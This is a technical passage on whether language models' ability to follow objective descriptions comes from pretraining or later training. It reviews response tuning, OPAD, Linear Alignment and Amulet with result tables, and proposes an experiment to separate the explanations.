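Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained models without teaching them any link between instructions and answers. They used the 1,030 examples of LIMA, a small instruction-tuning dataset, but replaced every instruction with an empty string. This "response tuning" minimises the average of

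−log p(response | empty string)

The model therefore learns what answers look like but gets no evidence of which answer belongs to which request. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on single narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title. A language-model judge then compared each model's answers to general requests with those of a model instruction-tuned normally on LIMA. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

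| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None after pretraining | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python snippets | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning produced nearly the same quality as instruction tuning. Some LIMA responses begin by rephrasing the request, which could have indirectly taught the link between instructions and responses, but removing most of the rephrasing left OLMo's result almost unchanged. The OLMo result is important because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in pretraining, which is not known to be true of Llama 2.

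In a second test, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct response to an instruction than to the response to another, randomly chosen instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would succeed half the time. Pretrained Llama 2 succeeded 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. So the pretrained model could already match answers to requests, even though it rarely wrote a usable answer. It plausibly gave even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer, such as a continuation of the user's list of questions.

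Hewitt and colleagues even brought out the behaviour without training. They wrote three rules by hand: gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. Multiplying Llama 2's probabilities by those of the rules raised its win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%.

The Janus results are consistent with this. With the test's system messages in the prompt, the pretrained Mistral 7B scored 2.23. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, with no objectives described, produced about 85% of the rise from 2.23 to Janus's 4.17. The backbone also mattered more than the number of messages. Replacing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3 8B on the same training data raised the average score, with the five test sets weighted equally, from 4.19 to 4.34, though part of this may be better general quality.

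None of this shows that pretraining is enough for unusual objectives, because Hewitt and colleagues tested ordinary requests and their judge looked for good answers. Their single-task models also kept some of their training habits. The poetry model wrote recipes when asked, but it stuck to the style of its training data when a request resembled the training prompts. By analogy, a chat model should have the most trouble when an unusual objective comes with a familiar question, such as a request to explain autumn leaves with deliberate mistakes.

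Results since 2024 are mixed. *Spectrum Tuning* suggests that pretrained models already have some of the ability and can lose it during ordinary instruction tuning. But PolicyShiftGuard's backbone got none of the pairs right under held-out policies until it had specialised training. Hewitt and colleagues note that many developers now include instruction data in pretraining. This makes the question harder to study, because a model that has only been pretrained may already have seen thousands of instructions with answers.

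### Strengthening a description during decoding

If a pretrained concept has too little influence on the answer, it should be possible to increase that influence without training. Principle-guided decoding does this by running the model twice for each token, once with the description in the prompt and once without. The difference between the two sets of token probabilities shows which tokens the description makes more likely, and the method amplifies that difference before choosing the next token.

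Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, call their version OPAD. Leaving out a term for the previous token, which is the same for every candidate and cancels, their formula amounts to

new probability ∝ p(token | x, d) · [p(token | x, d) / p(token | x)]^(1/β)

The constant β controls the strength. A very large β gives ordinary prompting, and a smaller one exaggerates the description's effect.

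Suppose the description is "use words that a six-year-old knows" and the answer so far reads "In autumn, leaves lose their". For simplicity, only two tokens can come next, and their probabilities are invented.

| | "chlorophyll" | "green" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the description | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| With the description | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| OPAD, β = 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| OPAD, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
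| OPAD, β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

For β = 1, the two products are 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.40 × 2 = 0.80. Dividing each by their sum of 1.25 gives 0.36 and 0.64. A model that always picks the most likely token would write "chlorophyll" under ordinary prompting, even though the description doubled the probability of "green". With OPAD it writes "green" at all three settings.

OPAD can only amplify a change that the description already makes to the model's probabilities. If the description left both probabilities unchanged, the ratios would be 1 and OPAD would have no effect. If the model misread the description and made "chlorophyll" more likely, OPAD would make the error worse.

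Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier version of the idea in *Linear Alignment*. They treat the difference between the two outputs as the direction in which preference training would move the model, and take a single step that way. In their example, a user asks about famous mathematicians and the prompt adds that the user is a child. Ordinary prompting still gives a plain list, whereas Linear Alignment produces an excited account of Euclid as a "math detective". They report that the method, which requires no training, matches or exceeds reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness.

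Zhu and colleagues compared OPAD with ordinary prompting that used the same description. The table shows OPAD's wins and losses as percentages of 400 comparisons, with ties making up the rest. Llama 3 70B was the judge. Each role description is an instruction to answer as, for example, an experienced researcher.

| Model | Helpful and harmless dialogue: win / lose | Role descriptions: win / lose |
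| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32.5 / 24.8 | 30.3 / 22.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.5 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 7.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.8 / 25.3 | 46.5 / 15.3 |
| Vicuna 33B | 35.5 / 27.3 | 39.5 / 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.5 / 16.5 | 35.0 / 15.0 |

OPAD helped every model, and it usually helped more with roles than with general helpfulness, which these models mostly had by default. On dialogue, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was about level with a Vicuna 7B trained by DPO (37.0% wins, 36.8% losses) but did worse than one trained by reinforcement learning (35.8% wins, 42.3% losses). Exaggerating too far made the results worse. On the role descriptions, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 changed them from 55.5% wins and 7.3% losses to 39.0% wins and 48.8% losses. Decoding takes about twice as long because the model runs twice per token. Zhu and colleagues add that strict adherence to a principle can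 make answers formulaic.

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exaggeration many times for each token. Each round moves the current probabilities further from those given by the prompt without the description. Penalties keep the result close to the starting probabilities and to those from the previous round. A formula gives each round's result directly, so the repetition adds little computation. Most runs did best with 40 to 80 rounds and got worse with more.

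Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to rate how well the answers followed instructions. The scores here are averages over four sets of questions, for two of their four main models.

| Model and objective | No description | Description in prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, concise | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
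| Llama 3.1 8B, verbose | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2 7B, creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2 7B, concise | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2 7B, verbose | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Amulet scored highest in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, question set and objective, and Linear Alignment in 20%. For Llama, adding the description to the prompt barely changed the scores, while exaggerating its effect changed them a lot. Llama improved on both "concise" and "verbose", which are opposites, so a general improvement in quality is unlikely to be the explanation. Only a full flip test could rule it out. With Qwen, Amulet slightly lowered the score for verbosity.

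These gains show that the description already influenced the models' outputs, but too weakly. They don't show which stage of training produced that influence, because most of the models had already been instruction-tuned and all the objectives were familiar qualities or roles. Running OPAD on a model that has only been pretrained, with a less familiar objective such as "include more mistakes", would give better evidence of what pretraining contributes.

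### Concepts from pretraining, obedience from later training

The two explanations can be combined. Pretraining may supply the concepts, and objective training may teach the model to follow a description that conflicts with its defaults. OPAD rests on a similar assumption. Zhu and colleagues expect the method to help when a model has the knowledge to meet a request but complies only partly.

Their results by model size fit this view. Pythia, the smallest model, gained little on roles, perhaps because it lacked the necessary knowledge. Vicuna 7B gained the most, and the larger Vicuna models gained less, presumably because they already followed the descriptions better. However, Pythia comes from a different model family, and the larger models had less room to improve, whatever the reason for their better starting performance.

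The mixed view also predicts that objective training helps most when the description goes against a model's default behaviour. A model that usually gives accurate answers has little to learn from "be accurate", but it must override a habit to follow "include more mistakes". Existing results give this some support. Descriptions added little to Janus, whose objectives mostly describe desirable qualities, while CoSAlign more than tripled Llama's score on unseen configs that allow content it normally refuses. But these experiments used different models, scales and training methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

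Even if the mixed view is correct, a model may not need a wide variety of objectives to learn obedience. A few objectives with reversed pairs might teach it that descriptions override its defaults, and it could then apply this to any concept it knows. In that case the fourth premise would be false even though objective training was useful. The mixed view could also be used to explain every result after the fact, by counting any success as obedience and any failure as a missing concept. To test it, researchers need to say in advance which objectives conflict with the backbone's defaults.

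### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would keep the backbone and the training answers the same and change only the descriptions. It would also test the effect of the number of descriptions separately from the effect of how varied their objectives are.

Suppose a team collects 8,000 answers, with several different answers to each question. Most answers have more than one quality, so the team can truthfully describe the same answer in different ways. A short, friendly explanation of autumn leaves could carry "be brief", "be warm" or "avoid technical terms". The team then trains four copies of the backbone:

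| | 20 distinct objectives | 400 distinct objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 descriptions | 20 wordings of each | 1 wording of each |
| 8,000 descriptions | 400 wordings of each | 20 wordings of each |

The team trains a fifth copy on the same answers without descriptions, and a sixth on mismatched descriptions and answers, to check whether extra text in the prompt has an effect by itself. The team also tests the original backbone with ordinary prompting and with OPAD. The backbone's pretraining data should be public so that the team can search them for instruction data.

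Each model then takes the flip test for writers on held-out objectives, some welcome, some arbitrary and some contrary to the backbone's defaults. If meta-learning explains the ability, the effect of reading the description should be clearly larger with 400 training objectives than with 20, and extra wordings should matter much less. If pretraining explains it, the copy trained without descriptions should do about as well as the other four, and a stronger backbone should improve them all. If the mixed view is right, all four copies trained with descriptions should beat the one trained without them on contrary objectives, even with only 20 training objectives.

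Before training anything, the team could check whether the backbone already has the concepts. This adapts Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test to objectives. For two descriptions A and B and a fixed answer written for each, the team computes

log p(y_A | x, A) + log p(y_B | x, B) − log p(y_A | x, B) − log p(y_B | x, A)

The result is positive if each description raises the probability of its own answer relative to the other answer. As in the flip test for writers, any advantage an answer has under both descriptions cancels out. If the result is reliably positive for "include more mistakes" but the model still writes an accurate answer, the model can distinguish an answer that fits the description but doesn't write one. If the result is near zero, the description isn't shifting the model's probabilities towards the right answer, and OPAD would have little to strengthen.
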